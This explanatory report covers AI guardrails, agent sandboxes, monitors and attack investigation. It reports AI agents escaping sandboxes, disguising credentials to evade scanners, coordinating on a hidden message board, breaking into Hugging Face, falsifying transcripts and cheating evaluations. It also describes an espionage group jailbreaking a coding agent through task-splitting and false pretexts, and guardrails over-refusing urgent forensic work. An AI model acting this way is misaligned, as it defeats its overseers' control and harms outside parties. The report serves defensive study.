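| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Added computing cost (older pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
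| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and fairly convincing. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The target questions and payments also changed partway through the series, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

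Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final version. They also contrast the final version's rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but this makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the older figure was an increase in refusals measured on a different system.

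All these figures come from the company that built the guardrails. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a review by experts from many countries, is more cautious about safeguards in general and finds important gaps in the evidence on how well they work in real use. It also collects developers' own figures for prompt injection against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, which show that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time.

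If the ten tries were independent, that result would imply a success rate of about 7 per cent per try. By the same arithmetic, a guardrail that stops 95 per cent of single attempts would let at least one in ten tries through about 40 per cent of the time. A high detection rate for single attempts therefore gives limited protection against a persistent attacker unless the operator also responds to failed attempts.

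### Classifiers that read the model's activations

As a language model produces each token, its layers compute many intermediate values called activations. The first stage of Anthropic's final version is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. It then converts the total, z, into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

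Training the probe is harder because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening, and only one may later become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent throughout that opening. The team instead averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and gave most weight to the points where the score indicated harm most strongly. A single odd token then has little effect, and the probe can score the shared opening as harmless.

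The probe did almost as well as a small external classifier on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the external classifier, and the system refuses fewer than 1 per cent of those exchanges.

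A probe is only partly external because, like some other monitors, it reads the model's internal activity, although an operator can remove it without changing the model. This need for access matters most to a buyer. An air force that rents a language model can filter the text, but it can't read the activations unless the supplier provides them. A probe is also specific to one model, so someone has to check it and probably retrain it whenever the model changes.

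A probe's alarms are also harder to review, because a list of activations means little to an analyst, who could read a blocked message and judge whether it was dangerous. The probe depends on the model it is checking, so an attacker who tampers with the weights may change the activations the probe uses. Anthropic's combined design reduces this dependence for exchanges that reach the external classifier, but not for attacks that the probe misses and so never passes on.

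### What repeated blocks reveal

Anthropic's classifiers detect forbidden subjects rather than manipulation. Someone who openly asks how to produce a nerve agent will probably trigger one, even without trying to manipulate the model. An attacker who manipulates a model into giving bad advice about aircraft maintenance probably won't, because the subject is permitted. A classifier can therefore prevent harm by blocking a request that isn't adversarial AI in the National Academies committee's sense.

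A single block is weak evidence that the sender meant harm. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 real attempts to get weapons information, and the guardrail blocks 95 of them along with 0.05 per cent of the harmless exchanges. That makes about 500 false alarms, so roughly five blocks in six involve someone who did nothing wrong.

Repeated blocks can be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single block if the false-alarm rate is low. In the 2025 bounty programme, Anthropic counted participants as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The prototype refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so an innocent user who sent 15 messages would have had almost a 99 per cent chance of at least three blocks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 18 million. Both calculations assume that false alarms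 occur independently from one message to the next.

One person's messages are not independent, however. If a toxicologist's work triggers a false alarm on 2 per cent of her messages, she will get an average of four blocks per 200 messages, and a simple count of blocks would make her look like an attacker.

The content and order of a user's messages can help an investigator tell an attacker from a legitimate user. A legitimate user's blocked messages would probably concern various questions from her work, while an attacker is likely to reword the same forbidden question after each block. In the 2026 trial, participants made about 114 attempts an hour, and the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At that pace, an attacker would send more than 3,000 related messages before succeeding, which gives an investigator far more to examine than one blocked request.

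A pattern of repeated blocks is harder to find if the attacker uses many accounts or develops the attack on another system. If the attack is an indirect prompt injection, hidden in an email or a web page, the account with the repeated blocks may belong to the victim.

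## Monitoring and fencing AI agents

The outer layer around an agent has to limit and monitor what the agent's tools do, as well as filter the model's text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes between tools that only retrieve information, such as web search or file reading, and tools that change something, such as those that send emails or run programs.

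### Why single actions can look harmless

An agent works in a loop. It reads a request, makes a plan, picks a tool, uses it, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many times in one task.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It opens an emailed invoice, copies the account number, updates the supplier's record and schedules a payment of £4,000. It takes the same steps in the same order whether the invoice is genuine or forged. A text filter finds no forbidden subject, and a fence that stops payments above £5,000 lets this one through. To detect the fraud, a monitor would have to connect the payment with the email the account number came from.

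Testers can't try every sequence of tool calls in advance. If an agent has 20 tools, a tester can examine each of them in an afternoon, but there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to use them in a sequence of ten steps. The number is even larger if it includes the different files, recipients and amounts each call could involve.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that testers should judge whole sequences of decisions in realistic conditions. This is difficult because an agent may take different steps each time it starts from the same point, and because a requirement such as "use tools safely", unlike a speed limit, depends on the context. Of the 262 papers they classified, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about whether a system remains acceptable over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount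 of research on each subject, not its quality.

### Permission lists

The simplest fence around an agent is a list of the tools it may use and what it may use them on. The list might let the invoice agent read one mailbox and prepare payments, but not delete records or open a shell. Conventional software enforces the list, so the agent can't open a shell even if the model tries to follow an instruction to do so.

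Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions of flexibility, and three of these matter most for data theft: whether the agent reads material from outsiders, whether it can reach sensitive information, and whether it can act on the outside world. An attacker usually needs all three to steal data through an indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads web pages and sends messages but has no access to private files has nothing sensitive to leak. If the agent has private files but reads nothing written by outsiders, the attacker has nowhere to put malicious instructions.

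This protection makes an agent less flexible. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, look things up in private files and send replies, so removing any one of these abilities stops it from doing part of its job.

Designers often compromise by letting the agent do routine work alone and asking a person to approve the critical steps. This works if few steps need approval. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, the approver spends more than an hour a day reading requests. After approving many harmless ones, they may stop reading carefully.

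A refused request can also be evidence of an attack. The invoice agent never needs a shell, so alerts on attempts to open one should produce few false alarms, and each attempt deserves investigation. An attacker who uses only permitted tools won't trigger a refusal, just as the hijacked delivery drone never crossed its fence.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a separate computing environment where an agent can run programs without affecting the host machine. Network limits control which other computers the agent can reach.

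In its August 2026 technical report on an attack by its own agents, OpenAI describes the sandboxes it used for research. Each run had its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a shell and a browser. A separate control defined the network boundary. Agents sometimes need extra software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through an internal service instead of giving them direct access to the public internet.

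A sandbox is weaker in one respect than the fence around a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's neural network could not alter the GPS receiver or the brakes, but a sandbox is software, and a coding agent has tools for examining and changing software.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model designed to work for very long periods found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked in the same way.

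OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A fence around information has to prevent the first leak, because leaked information can't be taken back.

An agent may be able to escape its fence through a connection it legitimately needs. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did, and some agents exploited flaws in those services. OpenAI is now adding a second, independent layer of network controls, so that if one layer fails, the other may still hold. It is also putting high-risk work in virtual machines, which separate an agent's programs more completely from the computer that runs them.

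Failed attempts to get out can give warning. OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 6 July, and later that day three attempts to reach outside addresses through it returned errors. Agents succeeded about 35 hours later. Someone who had investigated the errors might have found the next weakness before the agents did.

### Separating instructions from data

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do after a prompt injection succeeds. Another approach is to keep the attacker's text away from the part of the system that selects the agent's actions.

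CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a printing company and email it to her accountant. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
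2. A second, "quarantined" language model reads the untrusted emails when the program needs something from them, such as an invoice number. This model can return a value but has no tools.
3. Conventional software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a set of security rules. It might block an attachment addressed to someone the user never mentioned, or ask her to confirm it.

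Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward all bank statements to a stranger. The instruction may fool the quarantined model into returning the wrong invoice number, but the program has no step that forwards bank statements, and the model can't add one. The defence also works against wording that nobody has used before, because it does not depend on recognising the hidden instruction.

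Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks in settings such as email and banking. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. That drop seems acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account, given how often prompt injection succeeded in developers' own tests of major models.

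Some tasks are a poor fit for the design. If the user says "do whatever is on the list my manager sent", the privileged model can't write the program without reading the list. Agents are sometimes most useful for tasks like this, where an email is supposed to give them instructions.

The attacker may also supply false data instead of instructions. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack, for example when an attacker provides the values for a sensitive financial operation. In the forged invoice, the only false item might be the account number. CaMeL labels that number as coming from an untrusted email, and a rule could require confirmation before any payment to it. But honest suppliers also email their account numbers, so the rule would stop many honest payments too.

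CaMeL can stop an attack without anyone learning of it, as can blurring a picture to disable a backdoor's trigger. CaMeL produces evidence of an attack when a value breaks a security rule, but not when the program has no step that carries out the hidden instruction.

Other defences involve similar compromises. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no type of defence that combined robustness, broad coverage, low running cost and the ability to scale. Stronger protection consistently took more time and tokens. Researchers had concentrated on injection attacks, and most defences acted before the model ran, while a minority monitored its output. The survey also found few measures that allow comparison between tests, apart from the share of attacks that succeed. This makes it hard for a buyer to compare how many legitimate tasks would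 fail under each defence.

### Monitors that read a whole sequence

A monitor can judge each action separately or read the sequence so far. A case involving OpenAI's long-running model shows why reading the sequence is sometimes necessary. On one problem, the model saw that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to retrieve them, although they were private. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step might have passed a check on its own, but the model had written in its comments and its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

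After failures like this one, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the model's sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and either stops it or lets it continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI had already studied these failures, the model did not always misbehave again in the replay, and OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

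The judgement of severity also deserves some caution. One of the missed actions was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. A monitor has to act before anyone knows whether a command will time out, so what the command could have done is better evidence of the monitor's performance than the harmless outcome.

False alarms add up over the actions in a long run, as they do over the rules of a fence. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, a run of 2,000 harmless actions has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. A monitor that reads the whole sequence can dismiss an odd step when the surrounding steps explain it. Even so, OpenAI had to keep adjusting the first version of its monitor, which was deliberately cautious,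 to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In the credential example, this text made the model's purpose much clearer than its actions alone did. The chain of thought is useful evidence, but a company that rents an agent may receive only the agent's actions and final answer.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

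In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. No outsider had manipulated the agents, so this was adversarial AI in the second sense, an AI acting against its operator's instructions. The incident is still useful evidence about monitoring, because the agents crossed several fences over weeks and people had many chances to notice.

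OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its product safeguards to measure everything the models could do, so this was not a test of its full outer layer. OpenAI says its product classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output as unsafe. That is probably true, but the classifiers might also flag much of the permitted work, since the test involves attacking software. An operator would still need a way to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on an outside company.

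Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had reported that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in evaluations.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board on the internal package service. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

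The messages worked somewhat like prompt injections, although other agents had written them. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random, and nine of them had received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident. A design that separates trusted instructions from other text could therefore help even when there is no outside attacker, as long as it treats messages from other agents as untrusted.

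The division of work also made monitoring harder. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where other agents could take them. A monitor that saw only one agent's actions might have seen an agent find a credential or later use it, but not both. Shahriar and colleagues list communication between agents among the areas that existing tests cover least.

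Investigators don't fully agree on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat the evaluation and had inferred that Hugging Face might host its solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face would have struggled to guess either motive during the attack.

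### Who noticed, and how late

The table lists when people first noticed each event in 2026. Delays are measured from the start of each event. OpenAI's internal dates come from its own account, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them independently because OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of their review.

| Event | Detection | Detector and evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
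| OpenAI's long-running model posts work on GitHub against instructions; date not reported | During internal use | OpenAI, through limited and monitored use | Not reported |
| Agents begin leaving messages on an internal service, 12 May | Around 26 May | An OpenAI team, which observed the messages and forbidden internet access | About 2 weeks |
| Agents scan OpenAI's research network; start not reported | 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Not reported |
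| Agents gain administrator access to the internal service, 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's responders, after an outage and an alert | About 9 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | About 13 July | Hugging Face, from unusual patterns in its security data | About 2 days |
| OpenAI links its own agents to that break-in | 20 July | OpenAI's responders, by matching stolen credentials with Hugging Face | 9 days after the break-in |
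| Agents regain administrator access inside OpenAI, 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, from unusual account activity | Less than a day |

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to detect it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data. Several related signals together exposed the intrusion. These monitors were part of the outer layer around Hugging Face's own computers, not around the agents that attacked them.

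Hugging Face could tell that an automated system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

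OpenAI's outer layer had produced warnings before the break-in. On 27 June, responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On 5 July, another team of responders found that agents had administrator control of the service. The team took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

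Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The difference between missing a warning and failing to act on one matters when judging the outer layer. In late June, the response failed even though the monitor had worked. For 8 to 19 July, OpenAI reports no alarm that led its staff to discover the agents' internet access, although thousands of messages passed through one of its own services.

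OpenAI mounted a full response only after an alert on 19 July about a separate intrusion, in which agents had broken into its own research systems. OpenAI at first had no indication of a link to Hugging Face, but its responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Investigators there had already discovered that an attacker had taken two of those credentials, and the company had replaced them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI therefore needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish what its agents had done.

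Later audits revealed the scale of the incident and some of its origins. Wijk and colleagues studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. OpenAI also searched old training records and found that cheating had become more common while the models involved were being trained, a trend nobody had acted on before the attack.

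For its audit, Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their guardrails wrongly blocked these urgent requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to an open model on its own computers.

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since agents often stated their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI assessed this after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An alert one day before the break-in would still have come about two days after the agents reached the internet.

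A new rule for responding to alerts may matter as much as the monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that a serious alert is false. On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If OpenAI had paged its staff within half an hour of the alert and they had followed the new rule, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents reached those secrets.

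## From an alarm to the finding that an adversary is at work

About a week after Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in, investigators established whose agents were responsible. The premise that people can trace an alarm to an adversary depends on this kind of investigation, which starts after the monitor raises the alarm.

### Abnormal, wrong and deliberate

Investigators have to establish that something is abnormal, that something is wrong, and that someone caused it on purpose. Suppose a surveillance drone is watching a valley. If the camera picture is much darker than usual, something is abnormal, but the vehicle-recognition model may still label everything correctly. If the model reports an empty field while radar tracks three moving vehicles, something is wrong, because they can't both be right. It is an attack only if someone caused the error on purpose, for example by fitting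 the vehicles with panels designed to make the model miss them.

Most monitors show only that something is abnormal, because they measure how far a value has moved from its normal range. A cross-sensor check or a well-chosen fence can also show that something is wrong. Evidence of intent is much rarer, although the text of a blocked message sometimes contains it.

Naveed and colleagues include new kinds of input, random noise, gradual drift and deliberate attacks under the term "out of distribution" (OOD), so an OOD alarm doesn't rule out any of them.

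Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, similarly criticise recent runtime monitors for detecting that risk has passed a threshold without estimating where it came from. They propose a statistical model that divides the risk among a system's data, hardware and model, based on how the system interacts with its surroundings. They don't claim that behaviour alone can always separate the three. Even a correct division wouldn't establish intent, since a poisoned dataset and a carelessly collected one are both problems with the data.

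### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The National Academies committee recommends research on identifying attacks "in near real time", which it treats as an extension of intrusion detection, the practice of monitoring computers and networks for break-ins. Researchers in that field worked out decades ago why a monitor that performs very well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms.

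Suppose an AI service receives a million requests a day, ten of which are attacks. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other requests. On an average day, it catches 9.5 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are for actual attacks.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

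pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p fixed at 10 in a million and d at 95 per cent, the result depends heavily on f:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. If the monitor caught every attack but still raised 1,000 false alarms, about 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000. The lowest refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's guardrails was 0.036 per cent, which is 36 times that rate.

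The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58 per cent if it caught 70 per cent of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real.

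Axelsson then compared these requirements with published tests. The best detectors that looked for signs of known attacks had false-alarm rates close to 1 in 100,000. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times too high. In the largest test, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the designers had not seen before. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic.

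Security staff may also stop trusting a detector that raises too many false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how they respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. If security staff behave the same way, even the table's false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high.

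The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring than it looks. Axelsson calculated that a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but mainly because nearly all records are harmless. But a commander wants to know whether any attack got through today. If there were ten attacks and the monitor had an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 40 per cent chance that it missed at least one.

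Repeated alarms from one source, like repeated guardrail blocks, can make an attack likely even when attackers are rare. If one sender in 100,000 is an attacker and the monitor has the same error rates as before, a sender who raises one alarm is more than 99 per cent likely to be harmless. A second consecutive alarm raises the chance that the sender is an attacker to about 90 per cent, if false alarms are independent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting improves the defender's evidence but allows an attacker more time.

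### Which old objections to anomaly detection still hold

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why security teams rarely used machine learning to detect unusual network activity, although researchers published a great deal about it and the same methods worked well elsewhere. They argued that intrusion detection is a harder kind of problem. An intrusion detector has few examples of attacks to learn from, while a system that recommends books can learn from millions of examples and do little harm when it is wrong. In intrusion detection, every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack may do serious damage.

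The shortage of examples is now less severe for attacks that developers can describe in advance, because language models can write the examples, as they did for Anthropic's guardrails. This does not help much with attacks nobody has thought of. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity like what it has already seen than at picking out something new and malicious, and OOD monitors' poor results on altered images suggest this is still true.

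Language models have also reduced the work of reviewing alarms. Hugging Face used one to sort through its security data. Suppose a reviewing model dismisses 99 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones. That leaves about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones, which one person could investigate in a day. These error rates are invented, and the inputs that confuse the monitor may also confuse the reviewing model. But the objection that false alarms take too much work to handle has probably weakened more than any other since 2010.

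Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's result and what an operator needs to know. A detector may flag traffic that does not match a computer's usual profile, but the operator still has to work out what the mismatch means. The gap is narrower for a blocked message, which an analyst can read, than for an unusual pattern of activations.

Sommer and Paxson point out that network traffic varies so much from day to day that it is hard to say what is normal. Defining normal behaviour is harder still for an AI agent that may do anything from booking travel to writing software. The movement of an aircraft taxiing along one runway varies much less. This fits their advice to give a detector a narrow task and to be clear about which attacks it should find.

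Their view that deliberate evasion of a detector was a less urgent problem now looks too optimistic. They held it partly because evasion took an attacker considerable effort and skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. That case concerned conventional malware, but it shows how much easier it has become to adapt to a detector.

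### Rival explanations of an alarm

Even if the monitor is right that something is wrong, an attack is only one possible cause. The National Academies committee mentions dirt on sensors, heavy rain, gradual changes in the landscape, hardware faults and updates to a sensor's software. Suppose the drone's model reports an empty field, and radar shows that there are vehicles in it:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
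|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Dirt on the lens blurs the picture | Only one drone makes the mistake, and cleaning the lens cures it |
| Changed conditions | Snow covers the valley, and the training pictures contained none | Other drones make the same mistake wherever there is snow |
| Software update | New camera software alters the colours | The errors start with the update and stop when engineers reverse it |
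| Honest misuse | An operator flies much higher than the designers intended | The flight record shows the height, and the operator can explain it |
| Natural flaw | The model has learned to associate a common type of netting with empty fields | A clean copy of the model also misses friendly vehicles under such netting |
| Attack | An enemy has altered the model or disguised the vehicles to fool it | The errors help the enemy, and someone made a change that no harmless purpose explains |

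Investigators can test several of these explanations by running the saved picture through a trusted copy of the model. If the trusted copy finds the vehicles, the problem lies in the drone's own copy, its settings or its hardware. If the trusted copy also reports an empty field, the cause is more likely to be in the picture or in the model as the supplier delivered it. Running the picture through the version from before the last update then shows whether the update caused the error.

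Investigators can replay an input only if the system saved it exactly, along with the model's version and settings. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so investigators have to run the input many times and compare how often the error appears. Replaying is also a poor way to tell a natural flaw from a planted one, since a clean model can have weaknesses that look like a backdoor.

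Investigators can see how far the problem extends by comparing sister systems, which are other deployed copies of the same system. If a second drone over the same valley finds the vehicles, snow is an unlikely explanation, and investigators should examine the first drone's camera and computer. If every drone in the fleet started making mistakes on the same morning, a shared update is the likely cause. The comparison helps locate the problem, but it can't establish whether anyone meant harm, because an update that an attacker tampered with would produce the same pattern as a faulty one.

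Investigators then have to check where the data and software came from. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the hash of the drone's model doesn't match the one the supplier published, the file has changed since it left the supplier. A damaged disk could have caused the change, but a damaged file usually works badly on all inputs. A model that works normally except on one type of vehicle has more probably been altered by a person.

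An adversary's interests may also show in the errors, whereas snow and dirt affect vehicles regardless of who owns them. Suppose 5 per cent of the vehicles in the valley are missile launchers, and the model's last five errors all concerned launchers. If errors were unrelated to the type of vehicle, the chance of this would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Bad luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the model might be bad at recognising launchers. Investigators can check by showing it friendly launchers in similar terrain. If it recognises those, it becomes much more likely that someone is hiding the enemy's.

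This reasoning is reliable only if the investigators choose the pattern to look for before they examine the errors. If they try 20 unrelated patterns, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing by accident, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Access logs, which record who logged in and what they changed, can provide the most direct evidence of a person at work. A login from a stolen account an hour before the model's file changed would be hard to explain innocently. But logs cover only what happens on computers, so they miss physical attacks such as painting a vehicle or putting a sticker on a road sign. A capable intruder may also alter the logs, so operators keep copies that the system can't write to.

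We can combine such evidence by multiplying odds. In the earlier example, an alarm leaves the odds of an attack at about 1 to 105. Suppose a trusted copy of the model gives the right answer, which is 5 times as likely after an attack as after a harmless fault. Suppose also that a sister drone is working normally (4 times as likely) and that the errors match the enemy's interests (20 times as likely). Multiplying the odds by 5 × 4 × 20 raises them to 3.8 to 1, or a 79 per cent chance of an attack.

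These ratios are invented, and in practice nobody has good figures for them. Combining them also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. A failing memory chip in one drone would explain both the successful replay and the healthy sister drone, so counting both exaggerates the evidence. If we leave out the sister drone, the chance falls to about 49 per cent.

### A real identification: GTG-1002

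In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. The case is useful because it began with an alarm and ended with a named adversary. It fits the committee's definition of adversarial AI because the group manipulated the system into breaking its developer's rules.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Their cover story therefore matched one of the rival explanations for an alarm, that an honest user is doing unusual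 work.

In mid-September, Anthropic detected "suspicious activity" that an investigation later found was espionage. The full report says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests that accumulated activity exposed the campaign when single requests had not, as we would expect from the arithmetic of repeated alarms. But Anthropic doesn't say which monitor raised the alarm, how long the campaign had been running, or how many false alarms the same monitor produced, so the case shows that detection is possible but not how reliable it is.

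The investigation took ten days. Anthropic's staff mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Working outwards from known accounts would have eased the base-rate problem. If one request in 1,000 from linked accounts is an attack, instead of one in 100,000, about half of the alarms from the monitor in the earlier example would be correct, instead of less than 1 per cent.

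Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It had to verify them because Claude sometimes claimed to have found credentials that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a discovery. An agent's own record of its actions can help an investigator, but it doesn't prove that an intrusion succeeded.

The speed of the operation is good evidence of automation. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally gave the rate as thousands per second in its summary and corrected it the next day. Neither rate shows that the operation was hostile, because a legitimate automated security test can be just as fast. Anthropic could get better evidence by asking the targets whether they had agreed to a test.

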